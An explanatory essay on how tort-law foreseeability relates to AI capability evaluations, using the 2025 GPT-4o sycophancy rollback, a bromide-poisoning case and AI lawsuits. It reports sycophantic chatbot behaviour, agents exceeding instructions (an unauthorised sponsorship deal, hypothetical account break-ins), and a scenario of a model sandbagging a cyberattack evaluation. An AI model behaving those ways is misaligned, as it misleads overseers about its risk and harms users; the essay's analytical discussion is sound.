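# Foreseeability in Liability Law and in Dangerous-Capability Evaluations

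## What it means to say that a developer should have anticipated a harm

In law, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated the risk of it before it occurred. Courts use this concept when deciding who must pay for an injury, and it now comes up in lawsuits over artificial intelligence (AI). AI developers face a related question before they release a model, when they run capability evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do. The evaluations relevant here mostly test for abilities that could cause serious harm. Courts work back from an injury to what the developer ought to have known, whereas evaluators try to work out which injuries could follow from a model.

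In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. The company began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the favourable results and decided to launch. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and the company's own published guidelines discouraged the behaviour.

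In Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), a ChatGPT user named Jacob Irwin alleges that the chatbot brought on a delusional disorder that put him in psychiatric facilities for 63 days. He attributes the disorder to a sycophantic design and a decision to cut safety testing short, and calls the result "the foreseeable consequence" of that decision. Whether the short-lived April update contributed to Irwin's illness is a separate question of fact. The dispute interests both lawyers and evaluators because a company tested a product, released it, and now faces a claim over a kind of injury that its release tests did not look for.

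### Torts, negligence and strict liability

Claims like Irwin's belong to tort law. A tort is an act or omission that causes a legally recognised harm to a person or to property, and the usual remedy is money. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a surgeon who amputates the wrong leg. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed much of it case by case, so courts in different states can answer a new question differently.

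To prove negligence, the tort of carelessness, the injured person (the plaintiff) must show that the defendant owed them a duty, that the defendant breached it, that they suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. A defendant breaches the duty by falling short of the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonable person in the defendant's position. Causation has two parts. The injury must not have happened without the breach, and it must fall within the scope of liability, or proximate cause, which limits the consequences of a breach that the defendant must pay for. According to the Congressional Research Service, defendants are typically liable only for injuries they could reasonably anticipate.

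Strict liability applies regardless of how careful the defendant was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger biting off your hand and rubble from someone's dynamite blasting hitting you. The tiger's owner and the blaster must pay even if they took reasonable precautions, because the law classes such activities as abnormally dangerous. Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to these activities. A more common form of strict liability is products liability, which makes a commercial seller pay for injuries from a defective product without proof that the seller was careless. The plaintiff must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect proximately caused the injury, so anticipation still plays some part in the case.

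### How a model gets from training to release

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on very broad data so that people can use it for many purposes, including ones that nobody listed beforehand. According to OpenAI, in 2025 it followed this initial training by fine-tuning the base model on a wide set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model answered prompts, the company rated the answers with a set of reward signals, and training made higher-rated answers more likely. The signals covered correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answer, among other things, and their relative weights shaped how the finished model behaved. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes,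 each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI then put a candidate model through several checks. Automated tests measured mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, which the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harms by a malicious user and the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The company also tested its most advanced models for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and had people inside and outside the company attack the models to find weaknesses. The last check was a trial with a small number of real users. OpenAI also had evaluations of deception and hallucination (invented facts), but used them more to track progress than to stop a release.

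The results of a capability evaluation depend heavily on elicitation, which is the testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. A model that fails a task when asked plainly may succeed with a better prompt or with software to run its own code. So a report that a model "cannot" do something is always implicitly limited to the elicitation the testers tried.

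Developers can use test results as part of a safety case, which *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured rationale that an AI system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. The developer first specifies the unacceptable outcomes and then argues that deploying the system will not lead to them. The argument does not cover outcomes the developer failed to specify, however good the tests are.

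### What a developer knew and what it ought to have known

Actual knowledge is what a party knew, while constructive knowledge is what the law treats a party as knowing because reasonable inquiry would have revealed it. The phrase "knew or should have known" covers both. Without "should have known", a company could avoid liability by not investigating.

OpenAI's account of the April update bears on both actual and constructive knowledge. The company knew that sycophancy was a general risk but says it did not know before launch how sycophantic this version was. It was researching mirroring and emotional reliance but had not yet made that work part of its release process. A plaintiff would argue that a reasonable developer would have tested for these behaviors before launch, so the law should treat OpenAI as knowing what the tests would have shown. OpenAI could reply, drawing on its account,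 that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice to an extent it had not seen even a year earlier, and that no set of evaluations catches everything. Which argument is stronger depends on how much inquiry was reasonable at that date, which the definition of constructive knowledge does not specify.

### Five choices in any judgment of foreseeability

Anyone who calls a harm foreseeable makes five choices, often without saying so: who should have anticipated the harm, how to describe it, how likely it must have been, the date as of which to judge the defendant's knowledge, and how hard the defendant should have looked. Courts and evaluators often agree on every fact but disagree about foreseeability because they made one of these choices differently.

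A poisoning case illustrates the choices. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a medical case report, describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. After reading about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride), he had decided to cut chloride from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT, then replaced the salt with sodium bromide he bought online, which he ate for three months. He developed hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital, and his blood bromide level was more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, but when they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. The answer also included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning.

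Negligence law judges foresight by the standard of an imaginary reasonable person. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, stresses that this is not the average person, who may occasionally text while driving; the reasonable person would not take the risk. When the standard is applied to a developer, the hard part is deciding what this person knows. A chemist reading an answer that contains the word "bromide" would see the danger at once, but a software engineer might miss it. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, traces to the legal scholar Yavar Bathaee the sceptical argument that if the people who built a system cannot foresee what it will do, a reasonable person could not either. Abungu answers that the builders are partly responsible for the unpredictability, since they chose complex designs for accuracy over simpler ones that people could interpret. That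 is a good reason not to accept unpredictability as an excuse, but it does not by itself identify which harms the builders should have foreseen. Simpler designs would also have given up much of what makes the models useful.

Whether a harm seems foreseeable also depends on how specifically it is described. The same man's case could be described as "a user follows bad health information from a chatbot and falls ill," which is easy to anticipate, or as "a user replaces his table salt with sodium bromide for three months and becomes psychotic," which is not. Abungu observes that plaintiffs will describe the risk in general terms, while defendants will emphasize the particular chain of events. Abungu would have courts accept as foreseeable that autonomous AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight) may cause physical injury through misalignment, malfunction or misuse.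 Almost any injury fits so wide a category, so Abungu leaves a closer look at the facts to later stages of the case. OpenAI's response to the poisoning also bears on how broadly to describe the harm. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that a spokesperson pointed to service terms under which ChatGPT is not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. The clause may help the company on other points, but a plaintiff could also cite it as evidence that someone at OpenAI had thought about people using ChatGPT for those purposes.

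Negligence law sets no fixed percentage for how likely a harm must have been. Abungu explains that risk combines likelihood and severity, and that the law demands more care as either rises. A remote chance of many deaths can therefore call for more precaution than a good chance of a bruise. Evaluators have trouble estimating the likelihood. Balesni and colleagues break the risk from scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, into the chance that the system can scheme, the chance that it will if it can, and the chance that unacceptable harm follows if it does. A capability evaluation provides evidence mainly about the first of these. Balesni and colleagues add that current methods of quantifying such probabilities would very likely be miscalibrated.

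The date matters because knowledge accumulates. Courts ask what the defendant knew or should have known at the time of the conduct, and they try to keep out hindsight, the tendency to find an event predictable once it has happened. For a car or a drug, the relevant date is often the date of sale, but a chatbot keeps changing after release. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each with its own decision to launch. The bromide report came out in August 2025. Two later suits, both covered by Law360, concern the same broad use. *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* covers a man who says ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, and *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers parents who say it designed a schedule for tapering off their daughter's anti-seizure medicine.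 Whether a published bromide poisoning should have put OpenAI on notice of either danger depends on how generally one describes the poisoning, so the date and the level of description have to be settled together.

Finally, whether a developer should have anticipated a harm depends on how much effort it should have put into looking. The doctors needed only one question to get an answer that mentioned bromide, but they already knew what to ask. A tester before release faces an enormous number of possible questions about diet, and diet is one subject among thousands. Negligence law and product liability law each have rules about how much investigation a company owes the public, and evaluators have their own working standards for elicitation. A tester could also look hard and still find nothing because the system hides its abilities, a problem that older products did not present. Balesni and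 colleagues describe a scenario in which a system deliberately underperforms on a test of its ability to mount cyberattacks, and its evaluators class it as a medium risk when the true risk is very high.

### Foreseeing one event and foreseeing that some such event will occur

A developer may have no way of knowing which user will come to harm, or when, and still be able to know that somebody will. Suppose a behaviour has probability p of appearing in any single use. The chance that one use passes without it is 1 − p. If the uses are independent, the chance that n of them all pass without it is (1 − p)^n, and so the chance of at least one case is

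1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one case is about 9.5% over 10,000 uses and above 99.9% over a million. A test of 10,000 representative conversations would therefore miss the behaviour about nine times in ten, while a million uses is ordinary for a commercial product. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week when the company withdrew the April update. If each of them had used it once in a week, a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would have appeared about 5,000 times. Even at one in a billion, the chance of at least one case that week would have been about 39%.

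The formula assumes that uses are independent, but real uses are not, because everyone uses the same model and many people ask similar things. If a behaviour depends on a single hidden flaw that is either present for everyone or absent for everyone, a million uses may be hardly more likely than one to produce a case. The p that matters for liability is also the probability of the whole chain of events leading to an injury, not just of the model's behaviour. The man with the bromide had to find the answer, believe it, buy the chemical and keep eating it. Even near-certainty that some injury will occur does not by itself make the maker negligent. A company that sells kitchen knives can be nearly certain that someone will be cut, yet selling them is not negligent for that reason alone. Near-certainty shows that the risk could have been anticipated, but not what a reasonable company would have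 done about it.

Litigants already make claims about both populations and individuals. Tech Justice Law's complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its product would cause "some users" to suffer depression and psychosis. This is a claim about a population, so the arithmetic of repeated use applies well to it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports on a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues in that case that it could not have known what the shooter planned. This is a claim about one person, whom the arithmetic could not have identified however large n was.

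## How negligence law decides what was foreseeable

The stage a negligence case has reached partly determines whether a company needs to have foreseen harm to a particular victim or only harm to somebody. American courts consider foreseeability when they decide whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, whether the defendant breached it, and whether the injury falls within the scope of liability. A judge decides the first question, and a jury usually decides the other two. Most of the rules come from past cases. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises such rules in its Restatements, which courts may adopt or ignore. The relevant one is the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm (the Third Restatement).

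### Duty: whether the defendant had to take care

New York's highest court decided the best-known case on duty, *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.*, in 1928. Helen Palsgraf was standing on a station platform when two railroad guards helped a man board a moving train, one pulling and the other pushing. The man dropped a package wrapped in newspaper, which turned out to contain fireworks. They exploded, and the shock knocked scales at the far end of the platform onto Palsgraf. A jury found for her, but the court reversed the verdict four to three.

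Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, said that the guards might have been careless towards the man with the package, but nothing about a small package suggested danger to a woman standing far away. "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed," he wrote. On this view the railroad owed Palsgraf no duty with respect to the package, so there was nothing for a jury to decide. Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes the world at large a duty not to create unreasonable danger. The guards had been careless and Palsgraf's injury had followed, so for him the remaining question was how far to trace the consequences. Andrews called drawing that line "practical politics" rather than logic, and would have let the jury's verdict stand.

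The disagreement matters because a judge who finds no duty can end a case early, sometimes before the plaintiff has seen the defendant's internal documents. Section 7 of the Third Restatement largely follows Andrews. Under it, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care. A court may make an exception for a whole class of cases if it can state a principle or policy that justifies one, but it should leave foreseeability to the later stages. Abungu reports that courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty stage, and that New Mexico and Kentucky have since moved the same way. Kentucky did so mainly because judges had been too ready to dismiss claims without a trial.

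Most states have not followed. Abungu relies on a 2011 study by the law professor Jonathan Cardi, who reviewed case law from every US jurisdiction. Cardi found that nearly all courts consider foreseeability when deciding about duty, and that many cite it as the most important factor. They split about evenly among four approaches: asking whether the harm was foreseeable, whether harm to the particular plaintiff was, or whether the risk was, or referring only to foreseeability in general. They also differed in how specifically they described the harm or risk. Most examined the particular injury or risk. Others asked whether the conduct created a class of risk that included the injury, but they often had to examine the particular facts to decide. Only a handful consistently asked about general categories of harm.

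The differences between states could decide an AI case before trial. In a hypothetical from Abungu, a hospital uses an autonomous agent to schedule operations, and a heart patient dies after the agent wrongly gives them low priority. In New York, where courts look closely at the circumstances, the developer could argue that no reasonable developer would have anticipated the error, because it came from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. That argument might end the case. In Iowa or Nebraska, which follow the Third Restatement, the judge would start by presuming a duty, and the developer would need a policy reason to avoid it.

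Courts can also deny a duty even when the harm was plainly foreseeable. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), California's Supreme Court accepted that a worker who catches Covid-19 at work may well infect people at home, but held that employers owe those people no duty because the burden on employers and the community would be too great. Duties to avoid purely financial or emotional harm are narrower still. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, gives the example of a carelessly developed AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. Existing negligence law would probably give the customer no claim against the developer, however predictable the fraud was. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend developers' duty to cover AI behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.

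### Breach: what the foreseeable risk required

A defendant who owes a duty must meet the standard of care, and sincerely believing they are being careful is not enough. Rane illustrates this with the English case of *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), in which a man built a haystack near his neighbour's land, heard repeated warnings that it might catch fire, and said he would chance it. The hay caught fire, and the court judged him by what an ordinarily prudent person would have done. A developer who honestly thought its model was safe would likewise be in breach if a reasonable developer would have known it was not.

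Section 3 of the Third Restatement lists the main factors in this judgment: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions. Judge Learned Hand had put the same factors into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss, then omitting the precaution is a breach when

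B < P × L

Suppose a developer could prevent a possible loss of $5 billion by spending $2 million on a safeguard. If a reasonable estimate of the probability is 0.01%, the expected loss is $0.5 million, and omitting the safeguard is not a breach. If a capability evaluation then raises the estimate to 0.1%, the expected loss becomes $5 million, which is more than the safeguard costs, so omitting it is now a breach. The threshold probability is the safeguard's cost divided by the possible loss (B/L), or 0.04%. If the safeguard would remove only part of the risk, the expected loss it prevents shrinks in proportion. At a probability of 0.1%, it would have to remove more than 40% of the risk to be worth $2 million.

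P is the probability a reasonable developer would have estimated, so a company cannot keep it low by declining to test. Testing is itself a precaution. Suppose an evaluation had a 5% chance of raising the estimate to 0.1%. If it did, the developer would spend $2 million to avoid an expected loss of $5 million, a net gain of $3 million. The evaluation is therefore worth 5% of $3 million, or $150,000, and by Hand's reasoning a developer should run it if it costs less than that.

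Few juries do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The figures would also be hard to defend in court, because nobody can reliably tell a probability of 0.03% from one of 0.05% for a harm that has never happened, and in this example breach depends on the difference. The formula is more useful for showing whether a piece of evidence strengthens or weakens the case for a safeguard. A test result that raises the estimated risk tenfold strengthens it, even if both estimates are rough.

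The jury also considers the whole range of harm the conduct risked, and most courts do not require the exact injury to have been foreseeable. Abungu repeats an example of Cardi's in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because each exposed other people to the same dangers.

### Scope of liability: which harms count

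Section 29 of the Third Restatement limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. In one of its illustrations, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks a toe. Giving a child a loaded gun is careless because somebody may get shot. A broken toe is not part of that risk, so the hunter is not liable for it. Similarly, if a developer carelessly released a model that gives real help with biological weapons, that carelessness would not make the developer liable to a user whom the model misled about diet. The user would need separate evidence of carelessness.

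Two cases about the same fire show how much foreseeability depends on the evidence. In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, and hot metal set it alight. When the wharf's owners sued, the trial judge found that the defendants could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. The Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from Australia, ruled in 1961 that the defendants were not liable for the fire. Some damage from oil fouling the wharf was foreseeable, but fire was a different kind of damage. Until then, English law had made careless defendants pay for all the direct consequences, foreseeable or not.

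The owners of two ships damaged in the fire brought the second case and produced evidence that a competent ship's engineer would have seen a small but real risk of fire. In 1966 the Privy Council ruled for them. A reasonable person might ignore a small risk if avoiding it were expensive, but spilling the oil had no benefit. In Hand's terms, P was low, but B was zero or less. The evidence differed between the cases because the plaintiffs had different interests. The wharf's owners could hardly argue that a fire was foreseeable, since their own men had gone on welding, and at that time a plaintiff's own negligence defeated the whole claim. Lawyers in AI cases will have similar reasons for choosing what to prove. For example, a business that gave an agent access to its accounts may not want to argue that the danger was obvious.

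Courts are more willing to impose liability when the kind of harm was foreseeable and only the way it happened was strange. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy took one of the lamps, which fell into the hole and caused an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords held that it was enough that a child might foreseeably burn himself on a lamp. In *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), a Mississippi case, a young man was cleaning coin-operated machines with gasoline in a small room with a lit gas heater. A rat with gasoline on its fur ran from a machine to the heater, caught fire and ran back, causing an explosion that killed the young man. The employer was liable because gasoline near an open flame is an obvious danger,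 however the gasoline ignites.

Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. According to Abungu, the usual question is whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk, but a claim can fail if the type of injury was unforeseeable, the chain of events was unexpected or the victim was outside the zone of risk. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of an AI agent that breaks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. The plaintiff will say the harm was foreseeable because researchers have discussed for years the danger of agents pursuing goals by harmful means, while the defendant will say it was unforeseeable because the agent found an unknown flaw in one bank's login system.

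Under the Third Restatement's commentary, one can choose between these descriptions by returning to the reasons for calling the conduct careless. If a reasonable developer would have restricted the agent's access because it might misuse accounts, the particular flaw does not matter, since the restriction would have been sensible even to a developer who did not know about the flaw. This method works well when the plaintiff can name a specific precaution, but it is less useful when the complaint is only that the developer should have been more careful in general, because that complaint provides no specific reason to return to.

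### Harm through another person's misuse

Under section 19 of the Third Restatement, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's misconduct. Van der Merwe and colleagues say the modern trend is to treat a third party's misuse as breaking the chain of causation only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. In one of their examples, a company releases a model without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse or adding effective safeguards, and a criminal uses it to create a computer worm that causes millions of dollars in damage. They think liability is plausible in this case, partly because AI experts and the companies themselves have warned about such misuse. They add that foreseeability is pliable, and that courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair.

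Foreseeable misuse is not enough for liability, because ordinary business would then be impossible. The commentary to section 19 notes that a car dealer can expect some customers to drive badly, yet courts have held that dealers need not check whether buyers have a licence. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, and thinks it implausible that the developer should be liable simply because releasing the model made the theft possible. Misuse is foreseeable with both the worm and the programming lessons, but the burden of preventing it differs. Refusing to write a worm deprives honest users of little, whereas refusing to teach programming would take a valuable service away from millions of them.

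Test results can change this assessment. Everyone knows in general that criminals will try to use a new model, but an evaluation showing that it gives beginners unusual help with an attack raises the estimated probability and severity of harm and indicates which requests a safeguard should block. The evaluation would not identify the criminal, but section 19 does not require that. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the Florida State University gunman planned. That argument is not a complete answer if a reasonable company would have guarded against violent users generally. The plaintiff would still have to show what precautions such a company would have taken and that they would have prevented the shooting.

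### Whether opacity should excuse the developer

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that an AI system's autonomy can protect the people behind it from liability, because it obscures the foreseeability and intent that legal doctrines rely on. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent for a market report, and the agent sets other agents to copying protected material on a huge scale, which neither the user requested nor the developer planned. California has already limited this protection. As Yao (2026) explains in *Acting with AI*, the state's AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using its autonomy alone as a defence. A developer can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable on the facts of the case.

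Abungu argues that AI developers should be held responsible for the opacity of their systems, using an illustration from the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and colleagues. An engineer can define a coffee machine by what goes in (water and beans) and what comes out, and ignore where the beans come from. That choice of what to ignore implies a view about who is responsible for what. AI developers similarly choose a measure of performance and let training find whatever internal rules score best. Abungu names more interpretable alternatives, including decision trees and rule-based systems.

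Abungu argues that more reflective design could considerably reduce the unpredictability of such systems, in response to the objection that it is inherent. Abungu also gives little weight to companies' research on interpreting their models, because they treat it as secondary to performance. It doesn't help companies that the whole industry builds models this way, since courts have long held that a common practice can be careless, as they did with tugboats that carried no radios in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932).

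The weak point is the alternative design, because no decision tree can hold a conversation or write software as current models do. The choice was therefore whether to build this kind of product at all. That makes the question who should pay for the harm done by a useful but risky product, which is a familiar argument for strict liability, and Abungu accepts that many of the usual reasons for strict liability apply here. The precedents Abungu cites are not very close either. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), for example, two hunters fired towards a third man who could not show whose shot hit him, so the court made the hunters disprove causation. Both hunters had already been careless, whereas with an opaque model the dispute is often about whether the developer was careless at all. Still, a developer's knowledge that it cannot predict a system's behaviour is important in deciding how cautiously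 to release it.

Abungu's broad categories of foreseeable harm would apply mainly at the duty stage. According to Abungu, two other scholars take a similarly broad view. Maarten Herbosch thinks negligence law needs only targeted changes, because liability is possible if a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. Gabriel Weil would hold developers liable if they could have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise, and would apply this rule to proximate cause.

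A broad rule about duty would get the hospital patient's family to a jury, but the developer could still argue there that the scheduling error was a freak event. A broad rule about proximate cause would weaken that argument too. Abungu sees no need for one, arguing that existing rules already give both sides a fair chance before a jury. But Abungu bases this on the rules themselves, without data on verdicts, and also reports that most courts require close attention to the specific injury when deciding proximate cause. The proposal may therefore do more to put the developer's argument before a jury than to defeat it.

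Yao raises a different objection, that general foreseeability helps to show that some duty exists but does not establish how to divide the blame. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported on a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. It is easy to foresee that agents will sometimes exceed their instructions, but much harder to say how much of this loss belongs to a developer who let the agent make commitments without confirmation and how much to a user who gave it vague instructions and left it unsupervised. Yao would use the log of the interaction to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks a broad reading of foreseeability settles a case, but the two approaches are compatible, since a court has to find a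 developer liable before it works out the developer's share.

### Behaviour that nobody could predict

Weil also thinks negligence law has a gap that no broad reading can fill. Economists distinguish how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. A driver who takes a long scenic route puts more pedestrians at risk, but a court would not call that negligent if the driving was careful. In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil argues that courts in negligence cases look only for missing precautions. When harm comes from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent," a court can identify no reasonable precaution that was missing, so the victim loses. Weil therefore favours strict liability.

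Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk can itself be careless. Courts have said as much about other activities. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if cricket on a ground creates a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all." Ramakrishnan adds that society tolerates scenic drives but has no similar custom of tolerating dangerous AI releases. Ramakrishnan also says that no AI developer seems to have answered a lawsuit by saying its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent; developers have instead said that they took reasonable precautions.

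This reply seems right about the law. Courts can treat not releasing a product as a precaution, but the burden is heavy. B in Hand's formula becomes everything that users and the developer would lose without the model, and the plaintiff has to show that the risk was greater. Somebody also has to estimate the probability of behaviour that nobody has yet seen. The plaintiff in *Bolton v. Stone* lost because cricket balls were so rarely hit out of the ground that a reasonable club could ignore the risk. The fact that developers have not pleaded unpredictability is also weak evidence, since there have been few suits and most concern conversations with chatbots.

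So negligence law can hold a developer liable for a reckless release, but it doesn't compensate the victims of a release that was reasonable on balance. Strict liability would compensate them, though Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether it should. Ramakrishnan's main objection is that developers capture only part of the benefit their models bring, so making them pay for all the harm would discourage useful releases.

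Strict liability also depends on foreseeability. Weil notes that under the Third Restatement the key issue would be whether training or deploying advanced AI creates a "foreseeable and highly significant risk" even when the developer takes reasonable care. A developer that knows its models may do serious and unpredictable damage has arguably foreseen that risk, whichever rule applies.

Weil also raises the difficulty of proving causation. A plaintiff who proves that the developer carelessly skipped a test must also prove that running it would have prevented the injury, which is hard because models are opaque. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the burden of proof in such situations. When a company fails to warn of a danger, for example, some courts presume that the user would have heeded a warning. The analogy is imperfect because most people probably would heed a clear warning,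 but it is much less certain that a test would have found behaviour that nobody knew to look for.

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence gives better incentives when the possible harm exceeds the developer's assets. In one example, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause $200 billion of damage. The risk is 2% with no safety programme, and the developer can choose among the programmes below. The last column adds the cost of each programme to the expected payout under strict liability, where the developer can pay at most $5 billion.

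| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Cost plus expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million |

Hand's formula requires the comprehensive programme, which costs $150 million more than the advanced one but reduces the expected harm by $800 million. Under strict liability, the basic programme is cheapest for the company. A negligence rule leads the company to take more care if courts require the advanced programme, because it can then avoid liability by spending $50 million, which is less than the $60 million it would expect to pay with the basic one. But if courts require the comprehensive programme, which costs $200 million, a company that cares only about money would still choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy. So Ramakrishnan's argument works in this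 example only if courts require less care than the formula does, or if executives also care about their reputations and avoiding a disaster.

### Letting a malfunction stand as evidence of carelessness

Even a plaintiff with a good case may struggle to prove breach, because the evidence is inside the company and few outsiders understand it. Ramakrishnan points out that many leading independent testing organisations were founded by former employees of the AI companies and depend on them for access to models, so the organisations' experts may be reluctant to testify. The proposed solution is a malfunction rule, under which clearly flawed behaviour by a model, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide or endorsing a psychotic user's delusions, would alone be enough evidence of breach to put the case before a jury. The jury could then find for the plaintiff without expert testimony, but would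 not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care.

The rule adapts an old doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident that negligence usually causes. Products liability has a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests defining a malfunction as behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, that violated clear expectations of safety, or that went against the developer's specific intentions. A medical chatbot would meet this definition if it invented plainly false information, but not if it suggested a plausible diagnosis that turned out to be wrong, because careful doctors make such mistakes too.

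Inferring from a malfunction that the developer was careless is sound only if careful developers' models seldom malfunction in this way, which is doubtful when a model has a very large number of users. At 500 million uses a week, a behaviour that occurs once in a billion uses would appear about 26 times a year, even if the developer had tested thoroughly. A single malfunction is then weak evidence of whether the developer was careful. The rate of malfunctions would be better evidence, as would a finding that the behaviour appeared easily once someone looked for it.

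This objection is stronger against reversing the burden of proof than against the milder rule. Under the milder rule, the developer can show the jury its tests and its records of how often the behaviour occurred, which usually only it has. The plaintiff would still have to establish duty, causation and scope of liability, so a user who persuaded a model to do something bizarre might reach the jury on breach and lose on one of the other elements. The rule would also leave jurors to decide how much testing counts as reasonable care, based on whatever evidence the developer produced.

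## What a manufacturer is expected to find out before selling

The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (the Products Restatement) sets out product liability law's explicit rule about testing before sale. The rule applies only to products, and American courts have not settled whether an AI model is one. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product claims about a chatbot app go ahead, and some legislators have proposed bills that would class AI systems as products. An app sold to the public is the easiest case for a plaintiff, though, and Ramakrishnan sees gaps in what products liability covers, for example when a developer releases a model open-source or uses it only inside the company.

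### Design defects and missing warnings

Section 2 of the Products Restatement, which Open Casebook reproduces, covers three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as a bottle with a hidden crack does, and the seller is liable however careful it was. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative. The test for a warning defect is the same, with reasonable instructions or warnings in place of the alternative design. A seller is therefore liable for a bad design or a missing warning only if the risk was foreseeable, even though lawyers often call all of this strict liability.

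Most complaints about AI models concern design or warnings, since everyone who uses a given version gets the same model and no single copy is faulty. A plaintiff could still try to present the April 2025 update to GPT-4o as a manufacturing defect, because OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy and the model departed from them. A court that accepted this argument would not need to consider foreseeability. But OpenAI could reasonably answer that the guidelines described how it wanted its models to behave, while the update's design was its training, which ran as planned.

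If the plaintiff challenged the design instead, the obvious alternative to point to would be the earlier version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored when it withdrew the update. The plaintiff would still have to show that the risk was foreseeable at launch and that the earlier version would not have caused the same illness.

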